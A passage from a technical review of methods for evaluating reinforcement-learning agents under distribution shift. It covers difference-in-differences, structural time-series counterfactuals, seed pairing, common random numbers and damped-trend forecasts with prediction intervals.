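If the fault comes and goes, the choice of agent also depends on how often it occurs. When a share q of episodes is affected, an agent's average return is its normal return plus q times its impact. This is 20 − 6q for agent A and 12 − 2q for agent B, so agent A is better at every value of q from 0 to 1. A third agent, C, has a return that falls from 16 to 15. It does better than agent A on both cumulative impact and performance under the shift, but its average return of 16 − q is higher only if the fault affects more than 80% of episodes. At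 10%, agent A averages 19.4 and agent C averages 15.9.

The 2023 rule is thus a reasonable way to rank agents by sensitivity to a shift, but a poor way to choose between them.

### When there is no control run

Suppose a contractor replaces one of the sensors of a heating controller already in use in an office building. Nobody can repeat the following month with the old sensor, so the outcome without the replacement has to be predicted. Brodersen and colleagues designed their method for situations like this. They use a Bayesian structural time-series model, which gives a probability distribution for the missing values instead of a single guess.

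The model has two equations. F_t replaces Brodersen and colleagues' T_t because T already stands for the time of the shift.

y_t = Z_tᵀ α_t + ε_t

α_{t+1} = F_t α_t + R_t η_t

The first is the observation equation, which relates the measured value y_t, such as the controller's return on day t, to a hidden state α_t. The state is a list of quantities that cannot be measured directly, such as the underlying level of performance and its current slope. Z_t determines how these quantities combine, and ε_t is random measurement noise.

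The state equation describes how these hidden quantities develop. F_t carries them forward from one day to the next, η_t contains random disturbances, and R_t determines which parts of the state the disturbances affect. For a series with a changing trend, the equations can take this form:

y_t = μ_t + βᵀx_t + ε_t

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + δ_t + η_{μ,t}

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + η_{δ,t}

Here μ_t is the level and δ_t is the slope, and both can drift at random. The vector x_t contains other series that the intervention did not affect, such as the returns of similar controllers in neighbouring buildings. The weights β combine these series into a synthetic control, which is used in place of a real control run.

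The calculation goes as follows:

1. Estimate the model from the data before the intervention, including how closely each comparison series followed the target.
2. Use the comparison series from after the intervention to simulate thousands of possible paths the target could have taken without it.
3. Subtract each simulated path from the observed values. This gives thousands of possible impacts for each day, and adding up each path's impacts gives the cumulative impact.
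4. Report the average and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When there are many candidate comparison series, the model gives each one some probability of having a weight of exactly zero. It then averages over many selections of series, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice.

The prediction becomes less certain as time passes. Suppose agent A had no control run or comparison series, and its level was exactly 20 when the shift began, with no slope. The level drifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 per episode, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. After h episodes, the standard deviation of the prediction is √(0.25h + 1), so the 95% interval for the return without the shift widens from 20 ± 2.2 in the first shifted episode to 20 ± 7.2 in the fiftieth.

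A return of 14 lies outside the interval for the first 33 episodes and inside it after that, so by the end a six-point gap in a single episode could be ordinary drift. All 50 episodes together give stronger evidence, because the estimated total is −300 and its interval, from about −504 to −96, excludes zero. A control run in a deterministic simulator would give −300 for the chosen seeds without any forecasting error.

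Good comparison series narrow these intervals, but the intervention must not affect those series. Brodersen and colleagues give the example of an American advertising campaign that also reaches people in Canada. Canadian sales then rise too, so using them as the comparison makes the estimate of the campaign's effect too low. The relationship between the comparison series and the measured series must also stay the same after the intervention.

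Brodersen and colleagues tested the method on a campaign that had run for six weeks in 95 of 190 US market areas, chosen at random. The randomization let them compare the model's estimates with those from a conventional analysis of the experiment.

| Method | Estimated extra clicks | 95% interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional analysis of the experiment | 84,700 | 19% to 22% |
| Model with the untreated areas as comparison | 88,400 | 13% to 30% |
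| Model with web searches related to the industry as comparison | 85,900 | 12% to 30% |

The model came within 5% of the experimental estimate even without data from the untreated areas, although its intervals were much wider. When Brodersen and colleagues applied it to the untreated areas, where the campaign should have had no effect, it detected no significant increase. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single campaign with good comparison data.

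In tests on artificial data, the method missed a 1% increase about nine times out of ten but detected a 25% increase in most cases. Its estimates became much less accurate when the artificial series started to fluctuate more strongly 90 days after the intervention began. The same problem could arise with a deployed agent if a second, unnoticed shift followed the first.

Brodersen and colleagues criticise traditional difference-in-differences for treating successive measurements as independent, which makes its intervals too narrow, and for often comparing only two points in time. Plotting the impact for every episode shows how it changes over time, but returns from neighbouring episodes may still be correlated, so the intervals may still be too narrow.

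Fujimoto and colleagues say they chose DiD because they measure only one variable, the return. This reason isn't decisive, because a structural time-series model can predict a single series from its own past. A better reason is that they have control runs, so they don't need to predict what would have happened without the shift.

### Testing explanations of an agent's behaviour

An estimate of −6 points per episode doesn't explain why the agent does worse. To investigate, researchers can make changes for which different explanations predict different results.

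Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Toybox* that no existing system allowed experiments on counterfactual questions about agents' behaviour. They rebuilt three Atari games so that researchers could pause a game, edit its state and resume it. One was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Other researchers had reported that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks quickly.

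Tosch and colleagues tested whether one trained agent builds tunnels on purpose by giving it tunnels that were complete except for one brick. They did this for every brick in the wall and measured how long the agent took to remove it. An agent that aims for tunnels should finish them about as quickly on the left as on the right. This agent quickly cleared one column near the centre but was slower almost everywhere else. It hit the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged, which suggests that it wasn't building tunnels on purpose.

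Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) turned such tests into a general method in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. An analyst watches an agent, proposes an explanation of its behaviour, then uses a simulator to intervene. The simulator can rewind a run, change its seed or start a new branch from an altered state. Déletang and colleagues demonstrated the method in small grid worlds, generally estimating probabilities from 1,000 simulated runs.

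In one environment, a reward pill lay at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. One agent trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side with the pill. Another trained with all combinations of floor and side. Both found the pill at least 98% of the time under the first agent's training conditions. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, the second agent still found it in over 99% of runs, but the first succeeded only about half the time because it had learned to follow the floor.

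Another maze tested memory. A tile at the start indicated which way to turn at the end, and the agent could see only the tiles next to it. An agent without internal memory still chose correctly about 98% of the time. Déletang and colleagues suspected that it walked along the wall on the correct side and used its position as a reminder. When they pushed it to the opposite wall halfway through, its success rate fell to 11% for one kind of tile and below 1% for the other. After the same push, an agent with internal memory returned to the correct side and succeeded in over 99% of runs.

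Testing each condition separately can also show where an agent is weak. One agent was trained to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room, and it succeeded 96.5% of the time when tested with the reward there. Its success rate was 71% with the reward in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north.

Averaging over seeds can hide differences of this kind. In one of Interphyre's puzzles, a catapult has to launch a ball into a basket. On one seed, the ball reached the basket by bouncing off a second ball, so removing the second ball made the attempt fail. On another seed, the ball flew straight into the basket, so removing the second ball made no difference. Averaged over the two seeds, removing the second ball causes failure 50% of the time, which describes neither seed. Holland warns more generally that if effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the unit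 one cares about. Plotting the impact separately for each seed would reveal the difference.

Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes a lot of work, because people have to think of the right explanations and design a test for each. They also report no confidence intervals, so their estimates could understate the probability of rare failures.

Déletang and colleagues considered a case in which the analyst cannot rerun the agent. An unknown agent enters a room through one of two gates and picks up a red pill instead of a green one. To predict what it would have done if the other gate had been open, they trained two reference agents, one that prefers red pills and one that prefers green. From the reference agents' behaviour, they calculated a 99% probability that the unknown agent would still have chosen red. This figure assumes that the unknown agent resembles one of the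 reference agents, which a single observation cannot establish.

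## What assumptions does the causal estimate need?

The six-point loss estimated for agent A depends on the fixed seed assumption, which Fujimoto and colleagues state only for deterministic simulators. In many other simulators, some events are random, such as gusts of wind or the behaviour of other drivers. A causal estimate is still possible in these simulators, but some claims about the shift need more careful control of the random numbers than others.

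### The fixed seed assumption

Let X(t) be performance in episode t and X₀(t) the performance there would have been without the shift. As before, T is the time of the shift, G = 1 stands for the treatment runs and G = 0 for the control runs. In this notation, the assumption of Fujimoto and colleagues has two parts:

E[X(t) | G = 1] = E[X(t) | G = 0] for t < T

E[X₀(t) | G = 1] = E[X(t) | G = 0] for every t

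Under the first equation, both groups perform equally well before the shift. Under the second, the control runs perform as the treatment runs would have without the shift. The second equation implies the first because the treatment runs have not encountered the shift before time T, so X(t) and X₀(t) are the same for them.

Parallel trends, the condition that difference-in-differences (DiD) requires, also follows. The control runs never meet the shift, so X(t) equals X₀(t) for them throughout. By the second equation, both groups therefore have the same X₀(t) in every episode, and so the same change from before to after:

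E[X₀(t > T) − X₀(t < T) | G = 1] = E[X₀(t > T) − X₀(t < T) | G = 0]

The fixed seed assumption is stronger than parallel trends, which also allows a constant gap between the groups. If the treatment runs would have stayed at 21 and the control runs at 20, the trends would be parallel but the fixed seed assumption would be false.

The symbol E can mean an average over the seeds tested or over all possible seeds. Fujimoto and colleagues use the first, with ten seeds in their experiments. If every run is exactly reproducible, the estimated impact is exact for those ten seeds. Generalizing to other seeds requires a confidence interval, even in a deterministic simulator, because the ten are then a sample. The 2023 protocol ranks algorithms by cumulative impact without requiring such an interval.

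### Average effects and single runs

Three claims about a shift are easy to confuse, and each needs something different.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The shift lowers this agent's return by six points on average | The experimenter decides which runs get the shift, and nothing else differs systematically between the groups |
| The shift lowered the return of this particular run by six points | A deterministic simulator, or the same random draws for the same events in both runs |
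| A small number of runs is enough for a precise average | The same seeds in both conditions, and results that rise and fall together across seeds |

An experimenter can estimate the average effect without matching the random draws in treatment and control runs. Let U be all the random draws in a run, so that the run's return is Y₁(U) with the shift and Y₀(U) without it. If the experimenter picks fresh seeds for each group, U has the same distribution in both. The average return of the treatment runs then estimates E[Y₁(U)], the average return of the control runs estimates E[Y₀(U)], and the difference estimates the average effect. This is Holland's "statistical" solution, and it is easy to apply in a simulator that can start any number of fresh runs.

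The estimate assumes that the experimenter did not choose the treatment runs based on how well they were going. Suppose a heating controller's return varies by chance around 20, and someone introduces a fault only in runs that have averaged 22 so far. These runs would probably have fallen back towards 20 anyway, so DiD would show a loss of about two points even if the fault were harmless.

Fujimoto and colleagues list as a weakness that their approach "does not account for non-deterministic environments". This limit is stricter than necessary for average effects. If E is the average over all possible draws, both equations hold in a simulator with random events, and DiD gives the right answer on average. But if the two groups use independent seeds, they will differ somewhat by chance even before the shift, so the "before" terms no longer cancel exactly and the estimate needs an uncertainty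 interval.

The limit matters more for single runs, and some systems called "non-deterministic" can repeat a run exactly while others cannot. If a simulator takes its random events from a seeded generator, running seed 7 again without the shift reproduces the same run exactly. A real robot cannot repeat its run like this, and neither can an agent that relies on a remote language model whose random choices the experimenter cannot fix. In such cases, the experimenter can estimate only average effects.

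Suppose a simulated car crashes on seed 7 in fog but not in clear weather. To attribute the crash to the fog, the experimenter needs the pedestrians' random decisions to be the same in both runs. Being able to reproduce each run does not guarantee this. If a pedestrian happened to step into the road only in the foggy run, the comparison would mix the effect of the fog with the effect of chance, even though the clear run correctly shows what the program does on seed 7 without fog.

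In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) argue that an epidemic simulator can produce correct averages for every scenario and still give meaningless comparisons between individual runs, because the same random number can decide different events in different runs.

### When it helps to subtract earlier performance

With independent seeds, an experimenter can either compare the two groups after the shift or use DiD, which also subtracts the gap between them before the shift. Both methods are right on average, so the one with the smaller variance is better.

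Suppose there are n treatment runs and n control runs. Each run has an average return B before the shift and an average return A after it. Across runs, both have variance σ², and their correlation is r. The difference between the two groups after the shift has variance

σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n

DiD uses the change A − B in each run, which has variance σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r). Comparing two groups of n runs therefore gives

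4σ²(1 − r)/n

This is less than 2σ²/n only if r is greater than 1/2. Subtracting B removes run-to-run differences that last through the whole test, but it also adds the random variation in B.

If each seed gives a heating controller a different building for the whole test, a run that goes well before the shift will tend to go well afterwards, and r may be close to 1. If every episode starts from a full reset with fresh random draws, chance variation in earlier episodes doesn't predict chance variation in later ones, so r is about 0 and DiD has twice the variance of the simple comparison.

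A compromise subtracts only the fraction r of the earlier gap. Its variance is 2σ²(1 − r²)/n, which is never larger than the variance of either other method. The table shows the standard errors for ten runs per group and σ = 4.

| Correlation r | Difference after the shift | DiD | Subtracting the fraction r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 | 2.53 | 1.79 |
| 0.2 | 1.79 | 2.26 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
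| 0.8 | 1.79 | 1.13 | 1.07 |

The experimenter has to estimate r from the runs, which reduces precision somewhat when there are few runs. The threshold of 1/2 changes if the shift makes returns more or less variable. With identical seeds in a reproducible simulator, the choice doesn't matter, because the earlier gap is zero.

### Paired seeds

Using the same seeds in both conditions can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose agent A runs on four seeds, each with different weather, and has these average returns after the shift:

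| Seed | Control | Treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mild weather) | 26 | 20 | −6 |
| 2 | 22 | 17 | −5 |
| 3 | 18 | 11 | −7 |
| 4 (harsh weather) | 14 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | 20 | 14 | −6 |

Returns vary widely with the weather, but the loss is between five and seven points on every seed. Treating the eight runs as unrelated gives a 95% interval of about −15.2 to 3.2, which doesn't rule out that the shift is harmless. Analyzing the four per-seed differences instead gives −7.3 to −4.7.

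With n pairs, the variance of the estimate is

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations with and without the shift, and ρ is the correlation between the two conditions across seeds. With independent seeds, the last term in the bracket disappears. If the two standard deviations are equal, pairing is worth as much as running 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends paired comparisons for algorithms too. A difficult starting position may make both algorithms score badly without changing which one is better. Checking whether the algorithms' separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this shared effect and can miss a real difference.

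In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured the benefit in a simulated economy, where a government learns to set taxes and 100 households learn how much to work and save. Sharma trained the government with and without the option of paying everyone a basic income. Both versions used the same 22 seeds, which makes 44 runs. The government had one of three objectives: a larger economy, less inequality or a combination of the two.

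The table shows the estimated effects of basic income under the combined objective. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one household has everything.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
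| Taxes as a share of the economy | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

The paired and unpaired intervals are centered on the same estimates and differ only in how uncertainty is calculated. For wealth inequality, the paired interval is less than a quarter as wide as the unpaired one and clearly excludes zero. For income inequality, the paired interval only just excludes zero.

The correlations between the two versions in wealth inequality and economic output per person ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 across the three objectives. By the formula above, pairing is as useful as having about three times as many runs when the correlation is 0.68, and about a hundred times as many when it is 0.99.

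Sharma paired whole training runs, so these figures don't predict the benefit for a frozen policy under a distribution shift. Each seed determined both how a new government learned and the conditions it faced. Sharma suggests that the seed leads training to one of a few types of tax policy, and that adding basic income changes the policy only slightly. In a test of a frozen policy, the same network runs in both conditions and the seeds affect only the test. The correlation could be higher or lower, so testers should calculate it from their own runs, separately for each measure of performance.

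Pairing by seed makes the estimate less precise if the normal and shifted results are negatively correlated. For example, a robot may be better at reaching targets on its left than on its right. If the shift mirrors its camera image, the robot may do best on the seeds where it normally does worst. With a correlation of −0.5 and equal standard deviations, the paired estimate has 1.5 times the variance of one with independent seeds. It is still right on average, and an interval calculated from the differences is still valid.

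Sometimes the experimenter can match the environment's random events but not the agent's own choices. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) studied this case with a small language model that handled customer requests in a simulated office, where its software tools sometimes failed. In a diagnostic test on 16 tasks, the schedule of failures explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% afterwards. Giving two attempts the same schedule removes this share of the variance from the difference between them. The rest remains because the model still samples its words at random. Sakib set the mix of failures so that luck would noticeably affect reward, and the shares would differ in other environments.

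Attempts that share a schedule also provide less information about the average reward. If the schedule explains 35% of the variance, eight such attempts provide only as much information as 2.3 attempts with separate schedules. A good design therefore uses many different seeds, each in both conditions, instead of repeating a few seeds many times.

### How matched runs drift apart

Two runs that start from the same seed may not stay matched. Each random event uses the next number in the generator's sequence, so if a shift makes the agent do something that uses an extra number, every later event gets a different number from the one in the other run.

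Buffalo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated infection. In the run without a vaccine, the first random number determines that person 1 becomes infected, the second sets the incubation time, and the third determines whether person 2 becomes infected. In the other run, a vaccine protects person 1, so there is no incubation time to set and person 2 gets the second number instead of the third. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore appear to infect or protect person 2, even though the two never meet.

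This misalignment weakens the correlation between the runs. It can also make the correlation negative by chance, and then using the same seed makes the estimate less precise than using independent seeds.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, measured how much it helps to match random numbers properly, using simulations of a programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth. When the runs shared only a starting seed, the programme seemed to increase deaths in some pairs of runs, although it could only save lives. With properly matched random numbers, this never happened. When the programme reached 10% of mothers, matching achieved the same standard error with 38 times fewer runs. When it reached 90%, matching needed only three times fewer.

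The simplest remedy is to give the agent, the environment and the shift separate random number generators. If a shift such as random camera noise draws from the environment's generator, turning on the noise also changes the weather or the traffic.

Starting each episode with a new seed, from the same list in both conditions, also helps. This matters for Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the new one. Suppose the simulator draws one random number per step, and a shift makes the agent lose its first game after 900 steps instead of 1,200. Without a new seed, the second game then starts at a different point in the random sequence than it does in the unshifted condition.

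*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) avoided this problem by giving each of 100 test episodes its own seed for the sticky actions and reusing those seeds in every evaluation. The paper compared different trained networks, but the method works equally well for comparing one network with and without a shift.

New seeds have no effect if nothing in the test is random. In Atari games without sticky actions, a policy that always picks its highest-rated action will play the same game in all 100 episodes. To get 100 different episodes, Nagarajan and colleagues began each one with a different fixed sequence of actions, which took the game to a different starting position. Without some such variation, ten evaluation seeds may provide only one distinct observation.

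Within a long episode, the experimenter can also tie each random number to a particular event. The generator then calculates the number from the seed and a label such as "infection, person 2", regardless of what happened earlier. But somebody has to decide which events count as the same. If a patient has an appointment with a different nurse in the second run, the random number could be tied to the appointment or to the patient-nurse pair. Buffalo and colleagues argue that no program can make this choice automatically, because it determines what "all else equal" means.

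Two runs can diverge even when their random numbers are perfectly matched. In Sakib's simulated office, both attempts may get the same result when they first look up an order, but one of them may already have changed the order. The estimate should include this difference because the attempts' different actions caused it. However, pairing becomes less useful as the effects of those actions spread. In Klein and colleagues' simulation of an HIV prevention programme, matching reduced the number of runs needed to estimate prevented infections by a factor of 24 over five years, 2.3 over 20 years and 1.4 over 50 years. Long episodes may lose the benefit in the same way, but a full reset between episodes restores the match.

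Hardware can also cause differences. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that identical seeds may give different results on such hardware, and they followed the published advice for PyTorch, a neural network library, to control this.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained agents to play the game Breakout, with five runs in each of several conditions. When they fixed every seed and set the processor to calculate deterministically, all five runs were identical. With the same seeds but ordinary processor settings, the standard deviation of the final scores was 12% of their mean.

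This figure is for training, where small errors change what the agent learns and then accumulate. A frozen policy doesn't learn, so errors can't accumulate in its network. But a tiny difference can still change which of two closely rated actions it picks, and so change the rest of the run. Nagarajan and colleagues also got different learning curves from the same deterministic program on two machines, so treatment and control runs should use the same hardware and software.

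Finally, information can carry over between episodes, because some policies keep an internal memory and some programs continually adjust how they scale observations. Unless the experimenter also resets these, a shift in episode 51 can still affect episode 60, even if the camera is working again by then. The Atari tests by Fujimoto and colleagues have a similar carryover because they count each life as an episode, and a new life usually continues the same game.

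If an agent would keep its memory in real use, carry-over between episodes is part of the shift's impact rather than a mistake. But ten runs with 50 shifted episodes each then provide ten independent observations, not 500, and the confidence interval has to be based on those ten.

Two checks can reveal many of these problems before the experiment starts. The first is to run the control condition twice with the same seeds, which should give identical results. The second is to use the real shift's code to apply a shift of zero strength, such as camera noise with a standard deviation of zero. Any difference from the control run shows that the random numbers no longer match. A match is reassuring but not conclusive, because a shift of zero strength doesn't change the agent's actions and so can't reveal mismatches that start with a changed action. Buffalo and colleagues suggest a test similar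 to this second check, using a placebo vaccine.

### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Even a perfect causal estimate for one trained agent is not an estimate for the algorithm that trained it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares an agent to an individual rat and an algorithm to a subspecies of rat. Running the same rat through a maze 100 times gives a good estimate of that rat's ability, but it doesn't show how much ability varies across the subspecies.

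Evaluation seeds vary the test conditions, while training seeds produce different agents. Suppose an experimenter trains K agents with different training seeds and tests each on M evaluation seeds of its own. Let τ² be the variance of the shift's true impact between agents, and σ² the variance of the measured impact between evaluation seeds for the same agent. The variance of the estimated average impact for the algorithm is

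τ²/K + σ²/(KM)

More evaluation seeds reduce only the second term. If τ is 3 and σ is 4, the same number of test comparisons can give very different precision:

| Trained agents | Evaluation seeds per agent | Standard error for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |

An experimenter who trains one agent and calculates an interval from its 100 evaluation seeds would get roughly the estimate plus or minus 0.8. This interval is fair for the agent but far too narrow for the algorithm. The experimenter also can't estimate τ from one agent, so no later calculation can correct the interval. Training more agents usually takes much more compute than running more tests, so experimenters are tempted to skip it.

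Differences between trained agents can be large. Nagarajan and colleagues trained five agents on Breakout that differed only in the starting weights of their networks, and tested all of them from the same 100 starting positions. Their final scores averaged 109, with a standard deviation of 47. These scores are from ordinary conditions, and the loss in score under a shift could vary more or less.

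Fujimoto and colleagues used pretrained Atari agents from a public collection, so their ten seeds varied only the test. In their power-grid experiment, one training seed produced the original team and another produced the trained replacements. Their estimates therefore describe these particular agents, but their protocol's ranking rule is about algorithms. To support a ranking of algorithms, an experimenter would need to train several agents with each algorithm, estimate the shift's impact on each agent, and calculate the interval from those estimates.

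Even ten training runs may be too few if failures are rare. In one example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of the agents trained with the DQN algorithm on a simple navigation task performed very badly. A sample of ten agents has about a 60% chance of including none of these failures, which makes the algorithm look better and more consistent than it is. About 30 training runs were enough to estimate its average performance accurately.

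## Can an agent's future performance be forecast?

A causal estimate requires control runs, which a deployed agent doesn't have. For deployed agents, the protocol of Fujimoto and colleagues instead relies on forecasts of performance 100 episodes ahead.

The data are the same series as in the causal experiments, the mean return over all seeds in each episode t. Forecasters usually write this series as y_t.

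### A trend that fades

Holt's damped trend method describes a series by two running estimates. The level ℓ_t is where performance currently stands, with some of the noise smoothed out, and the slope b_t is the change per episode. The first equation gives the forecast for h episodes ahead, and the other two update the estimates after each new return:

ŷ_{t+h|t} = ℓ_t + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) b_t

ℓ_t = α y_t + (1 − α)(ℓ_{t−1} + φ b_{t−1})

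b_t = β*(ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) + (1 − β*) φ b_{t−1}

The parameters α and β* determine how quickly the level and the slope respond to new data. The damping parameter φ, which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks the slope with each episode into the future.

For an agent with a level of 10, a slope of −0.5 and a φ of 0.9, the forecast for the next episode is 10 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 9.55, and the forecast for the one after that is 10 − (0.9 + 0.81) × 0.5 = 9.145. The sum of the powers of φ approaches φ/(1 − φ) = 9, so the forecasts level off at 10 − 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

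Now suppose the next return is 9 instead of the forecast 9.55, with α = 0.3 and β* = 0.2. The new level is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 9.55 = 9.385, and the new slope is 0.2 × (9.385 − 10) + 0.8 × 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.483. The forecasts now level off at about 5.04, so one return that was 0.55 below its forecast has lowered the long-run forecast by almost half a point.

Fujimoto and colleagues favour damping because it discourages forecasts of endless improvement, but it also flattens forecast declines. The table compares the original forecast with the returns of an agent that keeps losing half a point per episode.

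| Episodes ahead | Damped forecast | Steady loss of 0.5 per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.55 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 7.07 | 5 |
| 20 | 6.05 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.50 | −40 |

In a task where returns cannot fall below zero, the last figure is impossible and some flattening is realistic. But Fujimoto and colleagues also assume that performance under a shift will not trend upwards. If they are right, damping can only make a forecast more optimistic.

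The evidence for damping comes mainly from business and economic data. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) tested it on 1,001 series, such as company sales. One step ahead, the average error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% with a straight-line trend. At 18 steps, it was 21.7% with damping and 24.8% without. Damping made little difference for yearly series, most of which had strong trends. The 2023 protocol forecasts 100 episodes ahead, but Gardner and McKenzie wrote that it was "a matter of opinion" whether any of the forecasts they tested had practical value beyond about 12 steps.

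Over such a distance, the forecast depends heavily on φ. For the agent above, a φ of 0.8 gives a forecast of 8 after 100 episodes and a φ of 0.98 gives about −11, although their forecasts for the next episode are 9.6 and 9.51. Forecasters usually choose φ by how well it predicts one step ahead, so with a short, noisy series they can hardly tell such values apart.

### How wide the interval should be

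A prediction interval is a range expected to contain a future observation with a stated probability. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, it has the form

ŷ_{t+h|t} ± c σ_h

where σ_h is the standard deviation of the error h episodes ahead, and c is 1.96 for a 95% interval or 2.58 for a 99% interval. The textbook section *Prediction intervals* explains that σ_h usually grows with h, and that the standard calculations assume uncorrelated errors.

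Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction Intervals for Exponential Smoothing State Space Models*, derive formulas for σ_h by treating methods like Holt's as state-space models, the family to which the model of Brodersen and colleagues belongs. For the damped trend,

σ_h² = σ²(1 + k₁² + … + k_{h−1}²), with k_j = α + αβ*(φ + … + φ^j)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the one-step error, and k_j is the share of one episode's error that remains j episodes later. With σ = 2 and the parameters used above, the 99% interval runs from 4.4 to 14.7 for the next episode and from −2.4 to 16.6 for the tenth. The interval for the hundredth, about −36 to 47, is too wide to be useful. If α were 0, so that new returns never moved the level, the interval would keep its initial width. α therefore affects the long-range interval as much as the noise does.

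Fujimoto and colleagues use 99% intervals by default because 95% intervals from Holt's method may be too narrow. They cite *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the forecasting blog Hyndsight, which reports that nominal 95% intervals from this family of methods contained only 71% to 87% of later observations. The post lists four sources of uncertainty: random error, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that generated the data will continue unchanged. Standard intervals usually account for only the first. Chatfield (1998) similarly warns in *Prediction Intervals* that forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to past data suggests.

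A 99% interval is about 31% wider than a 95% interval. If the errors are normal and the only problem is an underestimated spread, this widening would raise actual coverage from 71–87% to about 84–95%, still short of 99%. It also wouldn't address the fourth source of uncertainty, the one that matters most when another shift may be coming.

### Testing the overlap rule

Under the protocol, two agents differ significantly if one has a higher forecast and their intervals don't overlap, but the protocol doesn't specify which part of the forecast counts. In one illustration, Fujimoto and colleagues point to the gap between the intervals at the end of the plot, and in another they note that the intervals overlap at every step. Because intervals usually widen further into the forecast, two agents can differ significantly in the first forecast episode but not in the hundredth.

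A simple case shows how strict the rule can be. Agent A has a mean return of 20 under the shift and agent B has a mean of 14. Neither has a trend, and the returns of a single run vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 4. Averaging ten independent runs reduces this to 4/√10 = 1.26, so the 99% prediction intervals are

20 ± 3.3 and 14 ± 3.3

After 100 independent episodes of ten runs each, a 99% confidence interval for the difference between the means is about 5.5 to 6.5, so agent A is practically certain to be better on average. Under the rule, however, the difference is not significant, because agent A's interval starts at 16.7 and overlaps agent B's, which ends at 17.3.

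Recording more episodes would not change the rule's result. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about a mean, so its width shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. A prediction interval also includes the variation between future observations, which remains even when the mean is known precisely. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction for tolerance intervals, which aim to cover a stated share of all agents an algorithm could produce.

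The rule is also stricter than necessary for predicting which agent will do better in a future episode. With these numbers, agent A's ten-run average would be higher than agent B's in more than 99.9% of episodes, even though the intervals overlap. An evaluator who wants to know which agent has the higher mean should calculate a confidence interval for the difference in means, while one who cares about individual episodes can estimate the probability that one agent beats the other.

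That probability is much lower for a single deployment of each agent. One run of agent A beats one run of agent B in about 86% of episodes, because the noise isn't averaged over several runs. For the same reason, a 99% prediction interval for a single run of agent B is 14 ± 10.3, about three times as wide as the interval for the average of ten runs. The narrower interval would contain the return of a single run only about 58% of the time. Someone who installs one heating controller or buys one robot therefore needs the wider interval.

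Averages also hide how erratic individual agents can be. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, the average learning curve of 50 agents trained to drive a car up a hill was fairly smooth, but the curve of the agent with the median score fluctuated considerably more.

Fujimoto and colleagues describe the most robust algorithm as the one with the most optimistic forecast and the smallest prediction interval. A small interval is only useful together with an optimistic forecast, since an agent that fails the same way every time also has a very narrow interval.

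### Smoothing before forecasting

The overlap rule is strict only if the intervals are wide enough. Smoothing the data first can make them far too narrow and lead to false findings of significant differences.

Fujimoto and colleagues plot their recorded returns as a rolling mean over 25 episodes, followed by the forecast. They don't state whether they fitted the forecast to the raw or the smoothed returns, so its intervals are hard to interpret.

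The difference can be very large. Suppose returns vary independently around a constant mean with standard deviation σ. Each new value of the rolling mean adds one return and drops the one from 25 episodes earlier, so it changes by

(y_t − y_{t−25})/25

The standard deviation of this change is √2σ/25, or about 0.057σ. A method that uses the last smoothed value as its forecast and estimates the noise from its own one-step errors would underestimate the noise by a factor of about 18. Its nominal 99% interval for the next episode would contain the raw return only about 11% of the time.

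A rolling mean can also create apparent trends. Neighbouring values share 24 of their 25 episodes, so a few returns that are high or low by chance shift the line for a while. Holt's method may treat the end of such a shift as a trend. Fitting the model to the raw returns and using the smoothed line only in the plot avoids this problem.

### When the order of the episodes matters

Forecasting a trend is useful only if the order of past returns contains information about future ones, and often it doesn't. For example, a frozen policy without memory may run in an environment that resets completely before every episode, with a shift of constant strength and fresh random draws each time. Every episode is then an independent draw from the same distribution. The shift may have lowered the mean, but there is no trend after that, and any slope in the data is due to chance. The Atari forecasts of Fujimoto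 and colleagues are close to this case because the attacks on the agents' observations occur with a constant probability.

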